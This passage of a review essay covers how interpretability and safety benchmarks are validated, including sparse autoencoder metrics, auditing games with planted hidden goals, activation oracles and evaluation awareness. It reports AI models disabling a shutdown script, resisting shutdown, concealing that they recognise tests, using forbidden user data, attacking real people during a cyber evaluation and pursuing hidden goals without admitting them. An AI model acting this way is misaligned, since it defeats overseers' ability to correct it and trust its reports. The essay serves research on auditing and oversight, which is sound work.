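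A better trade-off curve did not reliably mean better scores on the other metrics. The clearest case was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow concepts together (it is a different method from Matryoshka attribution). It was worse than TopK on the curve but best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and average interpretability but worsened absorption for nearly every design.

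These results show that the curve predicts the other metrics poorly, but they are weaker evidence about practical use. Several of the metrics only diagnose faults, and simpler methods beat autoencoders on some of the tasks. Chanin, who had helped build the benchmark, later audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data with 16,384 known features and checked whether the metrics matched the autoencoders' true quality.

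Two metrics did not reliably track the true quality of sparse autoencoders. The first measures how well switching off a few features removes a misleading association, such as that between gender and profession. A perfect autoencoder, built from the right answers, scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The metric's correlation with true quality was 0.65 when Chanin switched off ten features and −0.64 when he switched off 500. The second metric tests whether switching off the features for one category leaves similar categories alone. Its correlation with true quality was about zero at ten features. When Chanin switched off 500 features in autoencoders trained on a real language model, scores on both metrics fell as training continued.

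Two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka autoencoders had done best were therefore unreliable. The case for these autoencoders now depends mostly on the metrics for absorption, finding named concepts and changing single facts. Chanin didn't audit the absorption metric, and the other two did better in his tests.

He also trained four similar autoencoders three times each, to see whether the metrics could distinguish the effects of small design changes from chance. Only 7 of 34 measurements could, and four of those concerned reconstruction. Most measures closer to practical use are too noisy to guide small changes, which may help explain why the curve remained attractive. It detects small improvements precisely, although people don't know what those improvements are worth. The most reliable alternative was a version of Kantamneni and colleagues' test, which uses 113 datasets, compared with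 five in the original SAEBench test.

### Steering on AxBench

People also hoped to use autoencoder features to steer a model, for example by strengthening a feature for baseball so that the model mentions baseball. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this with simpler methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two models. A language model rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

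3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. AxBench also tests whether each method can detect a concept in a text:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
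| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, subtracts the model's average internal values on texts without the concept from its average on texts with the concept. It beat the autoencoder on both tests, even though the concepts came from the autoencoder's list of feature labels.

The last two rows show that the labels were part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the best feature for a concept, detection improved greatly, though a program that only counted words did about as well (0.914). Steering didn't improve. A feature can be active whenever a text mentions baseball and still have little effect on whether a model writes about it.

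Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched features to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features came close to AxBench's result for LoRA. Prompting was still better.

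This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated the best autoencoder features. However, Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts that their features matched well, while the LoRA result covers AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so some of them may have been easier. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering with features in products, because it damages the model in a controlled way. They consider steering more useful for checking what a feature does.

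### Random models and random features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the idea of the 2018 test to autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had randomised. For the largest model, autoencoder features from the random copy, which had learned nothing about language, got interpretability scores that overlapped with those from the trained model. A control that replaced the representation of each word with fresh random numbers scored close to chance. The smallest models did show a gap in scores between trained and random weights.

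The scores were high partly because many features in the random models responded to a single word. Such a feature is easy to describe and predict, and it requires no learning because the word is already in the input. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models but not in the random ones. Heap and colleagues could therefore tell the models apart by measuring how many different words activated a feature, which the standard scores did not reflect.

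Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but made parts of the autoencoder random. In some versions, they fixed either the feature directions or the weights that determine when each feature is active. In another, the directions could move, but only to within about 37 degrees of their random starting points. The paper's main comparison gives these scores:

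| Test | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding named concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing single facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The result shows that a researcher can't infer from scores like these that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses. Ordinary autoencoders may still find something real, since the partly random ones they were compared with also learned a good deal. Training adjusted everything that Korznikov and colleagues had not fixed.

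Korznikov and colleagues also tested this on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. The designs found the common features and missed almost all the rare ones, which is a concern for safety because a dangerous behaviour may be rare. The figures depend on how the researchers built the data. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered 3 out of 3,200.

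### Finding what nobody was looking for

Sparse autoencoders did badly mostly on concepts that people had named in advance, such as those on the public leaderboard. Unlike linear probes and difference in means, an autoencoder doesn't need examples of a concept, so researchers can look through its features for concepts they didn't expect.

Researchers have used autoencoders to find that a model distinguishes between people and places it knows facts about and those it doesn't, and that a model can plan ahead without saying so. They have also used them to uncover a hidden goal that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained a model to pursue. Other researchers searched for the goal without knowing what it was. Finding a hidden goal is much closer to safety-relevant understanding than improving reconstruction is, because a developer might well refuse to release a model after such a discovery. Despite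 their negative results, Smith and colleagues were particularly hopeful about using autoencoders to investigate mysterious behaviour in this way.

The evidence for this use consists mostly of individual successes, and few studies compare autoencoders carefully with other methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* makes this criticism of three earlier applications, each of which examined a single example in detail. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simpler methods could detect misleading patterns in a dataset about as well as autoencoders. For instance, someone might have made the DeepMind team's discovery about question marks by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

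## Choosing the task from the safety goal

DeepMind's interpretability team concluded from its work on sparse autoencoders that researchers should name a safety goal first and then build a measurable task that tracks it, instead of starting from an existing metric. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) sets out a procedure for doing this. The procedure is based on one team's experience and supported only by examples, since nobody has compared it with other ways of choosing projects.

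### From a goal to a task

A project starts with an account of how some research could help advanced AI turn out well. From this, the researchers pick an aim, such as identifying hidden goals in powerful future systems. Nobody can study those systems yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task to run on today's models. For hidden goals, they might train a model to have a particular goal and ask people who haven't been told what it is to find it.

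Under DeepMind's test, a proxy is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they had made progress on the goal. Reducing an autoencoder's reconstruction error fails this test, because the team can't name a goal that it clearly serves. Researchers can disagree about whether a task passes, but to apply the test they have to consider whether success would show progress on the goal, a question they can easily skip when a leaderboard already exists.

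The researchers then try the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and design a new method only if these fail. DeepMind's team started this way when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and they stopped without studying its internals. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

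The researchers should keep asking how a method could do well on the proxy without advancing the safety goal. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get an excellent score and still miss a model that deceives people without admitting it. If better scores on the proxy no longer mean progress toward the goal, the researchers should change the proxy or pick another.

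DeepMind also allows researchers to start from curiosity, provided that they set a time limit (the team aims for two weeks) and then find a task that confirms what they think they learned. For example, one group found autoencoder features for people and places that a model knows facts about. They confirmed the finding by steering the model with those features, which made it invent answers it would otherwise have declined to give, or decline questions it could answer. DeepMind advises against exploring in toy models or GPT-2 small without a particularly convincing goal and task, because the findings may not carry over to modern systems.

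Researchers who choose the task from the safety goal first ask whether a problem matters, but measurability still influences what they study. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's approach, Neel Nanda describes choosing projects with a series of filters. The last one keeps only problems that researchers can study empirically on today's models. DeepMind recommends waiting on some important problems that don't pass, such as detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words.

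### Problems that ordinary training can't fix

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, gives interpretability researchers a complementary rule for picking projects, which is to look for problems where something blocks the usual machine learning approach. Ordinary machine learning is very good at correcting behaviour that people can observe, because they can collect examples, score the outputs and retrain the model. Marks therefore doubts that interpretability researchers will beat it at reducing sycophancy or preventing jailbreaks.

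One such obstacle is that people can't judge the outputs. If a model cheats on a programming task too subtly for reviewers to notice, they can't label the bad examples, even though the model may represent internally that it cheated.

Sometimes researchers can't get the right data. Suppose that every X-ray showing pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy one from another. A classifier can get all the training labels right by recognising the hospital, and collecting better data might mean moving sick patients. Marks and colleagues studied a simpler version with short biographies, in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They identified the concepts that a classifier used and removed those related to gender. The classifier then identified professions accurately, without their needing any biographies of male nurses or female professors.

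In the hardest case, two models behave identically in every test anyone can run, but one of them is waiting for a chance to seize power. A score based on outputs can't distinguish them, but a method that examines their internals might.

Marks acknowledges that he starts with tools and looks for problems that suit them, which is the reverse of the usual order. DeepMind likewise tells interpretability researchers to pick important problems that suit their skills. This is sensible if other people are working on the remaining problems, but it means the goal alone doesn't determine the project.

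### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, and the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's internal activations on a prompt about a test with those on a prompt about real use. They used the difference to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, and the measured rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

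Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a test in which the model had to build a content filter. It could improve its score by using 4.1 million samples of user data marked "do not use", but it normally refused to. When the researchers suppressed an internal feature for "fake or suspicious content", the model used the samples while acknowledging that this violated the policy.

In DeepMind's view, the case shows that a simple tool can be enough. The best method used a vector from a single pair of prompts, and autoencoder features did not beat it. The researchers only partly understood what was happening inside the model, but their result still met a real need, because anyone who relied on the 0% figure would have trusted the tests too much.

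Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more often than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in any of Anthropic's experiments, so the 8% figure doesn't show that it was worse than earlier models. The cause is also uncertain. DeepMind describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass, but Anthropic points out that strategic deception isn't needed to explain the result, since recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, features related to test awareness only weakly predicted which responses were bad.

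The vector might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could cause bad behaviour that would never occur in real use. DeepMind thinks this is unlikely here but important to check. One way to check would be to subtract the vector in ordinary tasks that give no sign of being tests. If misbehaviour rose there too, that would mean subtracting the vector does more than suppress awareness of being tested.

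### Test awareness since the audit

Apollo Research had similar doubts about Sonnet 4.5. It tested the model for deception and could not rule out that test awareness partly explained its low rates of deception, as Fortune (2025) reported. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also often remarked that it was being tested when scenarios tempted it to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone. Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations, so it did not publish them in full in the system card, which Simon Willison quotes.

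A model can also recognise a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Researchers who only read the model's outputs would therefore miss most cases.

The effect of this awareness on models' behaviour is less clear. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. In November, it published figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 from audits in which an AI investigator examines the model's internals and a judge scores the findings. The judge concluded that test awareness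 had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The pseudonymous writer cheema complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change. A developer who knows only the 43% can tell that the tests are less informative, but not whether the true rate of misbehaviour is higher or lower than the measured one. The 2025 audit did estimate this difference.

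A model can also become more dangerous when it wrongly believes it is being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in replications that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

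UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The safety goal behind the Sonnet 4.5 audit therefore still matters, although a method that worked on that model may not work on its successors.

### Auditing games

Tests of how well people can find hidden goals rely on models with planted behaviours. Like compiled models, these have a known right answer but lose some realism.

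In the best-known example, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores AI answers during training. Their training data described fictional flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and the model learned to include chocolate in recipes whether or not users wanted it. It also learned never to admit its goal. The teams that uncovered this goal relied partly on autoencoder features.

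Google DeepMind calls this game a proxy task that is fundamentally about understanding a model, but points out a flaw: the teams' dataset contained some of the obviously suspicious training documents, so a sophisticated text search could complete much of the task. An auditor of a real model might have no such documents. Marks also acknowledges that some methods based only on the model's behaviour worked well, so the game didn't show that interpretability was the best approach.

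Others have since built more tests of this kind. In December 2025, UK AISI published an auditing game that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). In AuditBench, the researchers planted each hidden behaviour in several ways. Some of the resulting versions are easier to investigate, but they may also show the behaviour more often, which would make them easier to catch with any tool.

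### Whether planted behaviour is too easy to find

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the training method from that of how often a model shows its habit. The version listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 covered 54 models made by seven training methods. Szablewski and colleagues later expanded the set to 61 and added 96 models that learned a habit from another model's outputs.

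Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless habits in small models with about a billion weights: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. The usual way to plant a habit is to train a finished model further, either on chats that display the habit or on documents that describe it. They also tried training on pairs of answers, teaching the model to prefer one answer to the other. They used each of these three methods with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which made six methods. For the seventh, they reran one stage of a model's original training with some of the data changed, so that the model acquired the habit during that stage rather than in later training.

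They adjusted the training until models with the same habit showed it about equally often when the relevant subject came up. They then used several interpretability tools to look for the habits. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal values. It examined those values on unrelated prompts, and an investigating model that didn't know the habit tried to work it out from the answers:

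| How the models acquired the habit | Attempts that identified it |
|---|---|
| Seven training methods, on average | 41.1% |
| Changed data in the original training | 10.8% |
| Copying a model trained on chats | 28.9% |
| Copying a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Copying a model trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

A tool that looks useful on models trained in the usual way could fail on models that behave almost identically but were trained differently. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the usual training data leaves traces in the model. A model trained to copy another is trained only on that model's ordinary-looking answers, so it may learn the behavior without those traces.

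Researchers can't make the test realistic just by diluting the training data with unrelated text. An earlier study found that dilution reliably made habits harder to detect. In the new study, it made them substantially harder for the oracle to detect in two of eight comparisons, substantially easier in two, and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods also varied by habit and base model. Shuffling the training data had little effect, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the differences, although Szablewski and colleagues tested this only for the cake habit.

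The tools generally worked best when they could compare a model with a version that lacked the habit. Auditors of a real model often have no such version, because nobody deliberately added its habits at a known time.

The study gives good evidence that results from one training method can greatly overstate what a tool can do. It can't show how large the overstatement would be for a model with a real hidden goal, because nobody knows which of the study's models it would most resemble. The habits were also harmless, the models were tiny, and the most realistic method changed only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect habits acquired earlier to be even harder to find. They advise benchmark builders to plant each behaviour in many ways, ensure that the models show it equally often, and include models that learned by copying.

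### Will people game the new tasks too?

Goodhart's law applies even to a task chosen for a good reason, as DeepMind admits. In the Sonnet 4.5 project, for example, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not make it commit blackmail in the test scenarios. A researcher who scored vectors by how rarely the model mentioned tests would have given these a perfect score. Scoring vectors by how much misbehaviour they revealed would have been worse, because it would reward any vector that made the model behave badly. DeepMind describes the right approach as optimising the suppression of awareness and measuring the rate of misbehaviour without trying to influence it.

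DeepMind's general answer is that researchers still have the goal when a task fails, so they can notice the failure and choose a different task. This works only if they have evidence about the goal from outside the task. Such evidence was easy to find with Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that it was being tested. The same failure could go unnoticed in a model that recognises most tests but rarely mentions them.

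A team that uses a task privately for a few weeks optimizes against it less than hundreds of groups competing on a leaderboard would. But private tasks lack much of what the common task framework provides, since outsiders can't compare methods or check whether the baselines were fair. Once other groups adopt the task to get those benefits, it becomes a benchmark like any other, and someone has to keep checking it.

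### Whether measured success crowds out understanding

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two ways of judging interpretability research: whether people learned something real about a model, and whether a chosen number improved. Its author worries that the second will displace the first. Studying a model's internals takes more resources than simpler methods do, but reviewers compare the results of both. The research that survives will be whatever beat the simpler methods, even if it explained nothing. The essay's example is the natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's internal values in words. Its creators concede that nobody can trace a description to a particular part of those values, and that a description may include things that aren't there.

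DeepMind replies that a task can test understanding directly. For example, researchers who think they know why a model acts deceptively can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. This is a good answer when understanding soon leads to predictions, but it is less help to someone whose research might take five years to produce one.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, defends that longer-term research in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published a few days after DeepMind's post. He wants to understand neural networks fully, for two reasons. Understanding helps most when competing explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be hiding its aims. It is also more likely to remain useful if future systems differ greatly from current ones, whereas people who don't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working.

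Gao wants researchers to measure how good an explanation is by replacing a model's internal values with values simulated from the explanation and checking that the model still performs well. All existing methods score zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so researchers use weaker ones. He also thinks few people want to write a paper that meets a stricter standard, because its results may be less impressive than those of earlier papers. To change this incentive, he wants the field to value rigour more.

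As evidence of progress, Gao compares the IOI circuit, whose 26 attention heads contain more than 1,600 channels, with recent circuits that explain roughly similar behaviour using about half a dozen channels and neurons. But his team found the recent circuits in new models it trained to be easy to interpret. He guesses that the methods can be extended to existing models.

One reader replied that no human could keep all the details of a large AI system in mind, and that if Gao would settle for more reliable answers to particular questions, his approach might not differ much from DeepMind's. The two sides do overlap, since DeepMind wants ambitious research to continue as one approach among several. But DeepMind would judge that research by what people can do with the results, while Gao would accept progress on measures of understanding, even before anyone has found a use for that understanding.

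### Curiosity and routes to impact

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the first step of the procedure in a reply to Google DeepMind. He argued that asking researchers to explain in advance how their work will have an impact steers them away from important discoveries. He said Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to have an impact within ten years.

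These examples are successes, so they don't show how often open-ended curiosity produces nothing useful. DeepMind's team accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected research, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team claims that the field already has too much, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work, but admits that the balance is hard to judge. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on the pragmatic approach that year, but this doesn't show how many would be ideal.

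Much of the dispute depends on an underlying disagreement about safety. Ngo thinks that only principled research is reliably beneficial, and that engineering fixes need some luck to help. He also worries that researchers with a goal such as stopping models from acting differently when tested could end up producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders instead of fixing the models. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, answered that most progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that such work can substantially reduce the risk even if some of it backfires. Someone who agrees with Shah has good reason to follow DeepMind's procedure, while someone who agrees with Ngo would want more people to try to understand intelligence itself.

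The way Lindsey's team works supports part of Ngo's case. They take an interesting question or behaviour and try whatever comes to mind until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check, but not as a guide during the research. In one project, researchers spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, with no clear measure of success. They did not have a measurable question until they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to this character. They could then ask whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable.

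The Sonnet 4.5 project also began with curiosity. The researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real, and found that it committed blackmail more often. DeepMind's best example of a proxy task therefore didn't come from following the first steps of its procedure. DeepMind attributes the success of Lindsey's five-person team partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models and private training data, where interesting, unexplored behaviour is easy to find. Most researchers don't have that access, so they have more reason to set a time limit.

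## What a better score allows one to conclude about safety

A researcher who chooses a task with a safety goal in mind still ends up with a score and has to work out what it shows. A better score supports a claim about safety only if five things are true:

1. The gain is real and did not come from tuning or chance.
2. It holds on new data for the same task.
3. It holds on related tasks.
4. It holds on the models that people are worried about.
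5. Someone could use it to make a better decision.

A researcher who is 80% sure of each of the five conditions, given the ones before it, should be only about 33% sure that all five hold (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Internal and external validity

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 papers on evaluation in machine learning. It sorted the failures it found into those of internal validity (whether a comparison on a single benchmark is sound) and those of external validity (whether the result carries over to other problems).

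Small choices can invalidate a comparison between scores. In machine translation, settings that papers often left out could change a system's score by as much as 1.8 points, while the top two systems on one dataset were 0.14 points apart. Even a valid comparison can mislead. Networks trained to spot collapsed lungs in X-rays scored well partly by detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Performance fell by more than 20% on the cases that mattered to doctors, which were those without drains. The original score was therefore least reliable for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

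Most papers give little evidence of external validity. Liao and colleagues sampled 103 benchmark papers from 2016 to 2021 and found that more than 65% used three datasets or fewer.

### From small perturbations to other attackers

Gilmer and colleagues had suggested testing image defences on kinds of change withheld from training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, did something close to this with 706 models. They first kept the standard attack but changed the photographs, using other collections of images and 15 kinds of damage such as fog and blur. Then they went back to the original photographs and used six unfamiliar attacks, including larger changes, recolouring and warping. These are the robust accuracies of four CIFAR-10 models:

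| Rank on the standard test | Year | Standard test | New or damaged photographs | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| 2 | 2023 | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| 70 | 2020 | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
| 72 | 2020 | 53.5% | 32.0% | 27.8% |

The model in 72nd place is a good baseline. It comes from ordinary adversarial training stopped at the right moment, which Liao and colleagues report was enough to match newer methods at the time. The 2023 leader beats it by 17.2 points on the standard test, far more than chance would produce, although the leader is also a larger network. The lead shrinks to 12.4 points on new or damaged photographs and 8.0 against unfamiliar attacks.

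About half of the gain carries over to other attackers, at least in this comparison. But the model in 70th place beats the leader against those attackers by more than ten points. Across all the models, robustness on the standard test predicted robustness on many kinds of new photograph quite well, but it poorly predicted robustness to attacks such as recolouring and warping, which don't follow the usual limit on the size of a change.

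Even the 35.8% is probably generous, because it is an average over six attacks that Li and colleagues ran separately. An attacker who could try all six on each image would succeed at least as often as with the most effective one.

The evidence comes only from research models and doesn't cover the models whose safety matters. These classifiers sort tiny photographs into ten classes. Li and colleagues also tested ImageNet research models, which lost an average of 27 points on changed photographs and 22 against unfamiliar attacks. A developer could use the standard score to choose between classifiers if attackers had to keep their changes small, but Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of attackers facing that limit.

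### From a secret word to a real audit

Several groups have tested activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's internal values. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried them on 20 models that play a guessing game, hinting at a secret word but never saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. On another task, involving hidden instructions, its lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%.

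The gain on the guessing game looks real. Other researchers had tuned the earlier tools by hand for each task, and the oracle's training had included no models with planted secrets. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from a model's internal values and answer from that, which anyone could do by reading the text. This is unlikely to explain the gain, because the text doesn't contain the secret word. The choice of metric can still matter a great deal. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle scored 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "no", but it ranked the cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83.

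The results on related tasks are mixed. In *AuditBench*, an investigating agent gets ten guesses to identify one of 14 hidden behaviours. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had fairly weak training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools made the agent slightly worse. The best tool used a helper model to write many openings for the target to continue, and raised the overall success rate to 58.0% without using the target's internals.

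An extra tool can still make a large difference in individual cases. One group of models was hostile to AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts without extra tools and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle.

*Would this change your answer?* tests the same kind of tool on behaviour that nobody planted. Its first author also led the original work on activation oracles, so he had no obvious reason to want them to fail. In one case, a Gemma model misdescribed the output of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. An agent that had read the original conversation had to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour. Activation oracles didn't improve its predictions, and neither did natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders.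 This held for agents based on models from three companies.

The researchers have a plausible explanation. A planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that is out of place, such as a secret word that is not in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, so the agent needs to know that it causes the behaviour. For the edits that did change a behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included such a causal link only 0.6% of the time.

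It's hard to tell exactly which step in the chain fails, because the new test changed two things. The behaviour was natural instead of planted, and the question was whether a particular edit would matter instead of what a model is hiding. An oracle that can't tell whether an edit would matter might still find a hidden goal. The test also excluded tools that work by changing a model's internal values.

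Finally, someone has to be able to act on what a tool finds. AuditBench's agents often had useful evidence but failed to use it. In one case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, and autoencoder features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

Bauer and colleagues made an oracle's answers on a secret-word task more trustworthy by asking each question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. The answers they kept were right 94.3% of the time, but the method gave an answer in only 19.4% of cases. An auditor could reasonably act on such an answer, but could conclude very little if the method gave none.

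A correct finding may also add nothing new. The paper on natural language autoencoders describes four cases in which the tool helped explain a model's strange behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* reports that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behaviour alone.

### Guiding a builder and certifying a system

A score that can't show that a system is safe may still help someone improve it. The computer scientist Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that people who defend benchmarks and people who attack them often have different uses in mind. A builder wants to know which of two versions is better, while a regulator wants to know whether a system is good enough to release. Since 1967, evaluation researchers have called the first use formative evaluation, which helps to improve something, and the second summative evaluation, which judges the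 finished product.

A builder choosing between models needs the test to rank them correctly, while anyone certifying a model also needs its score to be accurate. Suppose a regulator required a robust accuracy of 60%. The 2023 leader would pass with 70.7% on the standard test, but it scores only 35.8% against unfamiliar attacks. The ranking is more reliable than the scores themselves, but it also needs checking. A builder who used the standard test to choose between the leader and the model in 72nd place would have picked the better one on all three measures. If the choice had been between the leader and the model in 70th place, the builder would have picked the one that does worse against unfamiliar attacks.

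The two kinds of mistake also hurt different people. A builder who follows a bad score usually loses some time and computing power. Koyejo points out that the harm from a wrong certificate usually falls on users who had no part in the measurement. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a small trial first, but a regulator often can't, and companies will optimise for whatever threshold the law sets.

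Lawmakers already rely on benchmarks to judge safety. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, benchmarks are expected to inform the EU AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems, and will help determine which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Certificates work in some narrow areas, such as aviation and medical devices, but Koyejo thinks nobody yet knows how to build a general one for AI systems with open-ended uses.

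Most interpretability results are at best useful to people who develop tools. For example, knowing that one auditing tool beats another can help someone build a better one, but it doesn't show how often either tool would catch a hidden goal in a particular model. A developer needs to know that when deciding whether to release the model.

### Do safety questions have right answers?

Lotfi and colleagues think the difficulty is more fundamental than a lack of evidence. AI researchers used to ask whether machines could behave intelligently, and now they also ask whether machines can do so while being aligned, interpretable and safe.

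Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks worked for the older question because the task determined the right answer. A photograph either contains a bird or it doesn't, and the rules of Go are set before anyone plays. Decades of experience also showed that better scores usually meant real progress. They say that neither is true of the newer question. People have to debate what "aligned" or "interpretable" should mean, and nobody has established that better scores on the current tests mean progress towards either. If a field adopts a metric before settling these questions, researchers will make fast progress towards whichever definition caught on first, and may never find a better one.

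Fairness is one example, because several reasonable definitions of it can't all be satisfied at once. Suppose a test for fraud screens 100 people in each of two groups, and that 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second are guilty. In both groups, the test catches 80% of the guilty, and 80% of the people it flags are guilty. It then wrongly flags 10 of the 50 innocent people in the first group (20%) and 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). The test is equally accurate for both groups by the first two measures, but innocent people in the first group are four times as likely to be flagged. More data won't show which measure should count, so someone has to decide.

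But many safety questions have factual answers. The people who trained a model know whether it has a planted goal, and whether an agent broke into a computer network is also a matter of fact. The older question was also less clear-cut than the argument implies. Liao and colleagues cite a study in which five people labelled ImageNet photographs with error rates between 2.7% and 8.1%. In machine translation, people sometimes ranked systems in the opposite order to the standard metric.

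Lotfi and colleagues could reply that a test with a known answer can still be a poor stand-in for the real problem, as Szablewski and colleagues showed for planted habits. But whether planted goals resemble natural ones is a factual question, and agreeing on a definition wouldn't help much. It is hard to answer because researchers have no confirmed natural examples to compare with the planted ones.

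Their argument therefore combines two problems that need different remedies. When people disagree about what they want, as with fairness, they need to debate it before choosing a metric. When they agree but don't know whether a test measures what they want, they need experiments. Many safety decisions involve both problems. For example, how likely a model is to hide a dangerous goal is a factual question, even if the answer is uncertain, but people have to judge how much of that risk a society should accept before release.

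The warning about early agreement applies in both cases. Research on sparse autoencoders illustrates the danger with its early focus on the trade-off curve, but it also suggests that a field can recover. Lotfi and colleagues point out that a metric written into law would be much harder to abandon.

### Past successes and lost ideas

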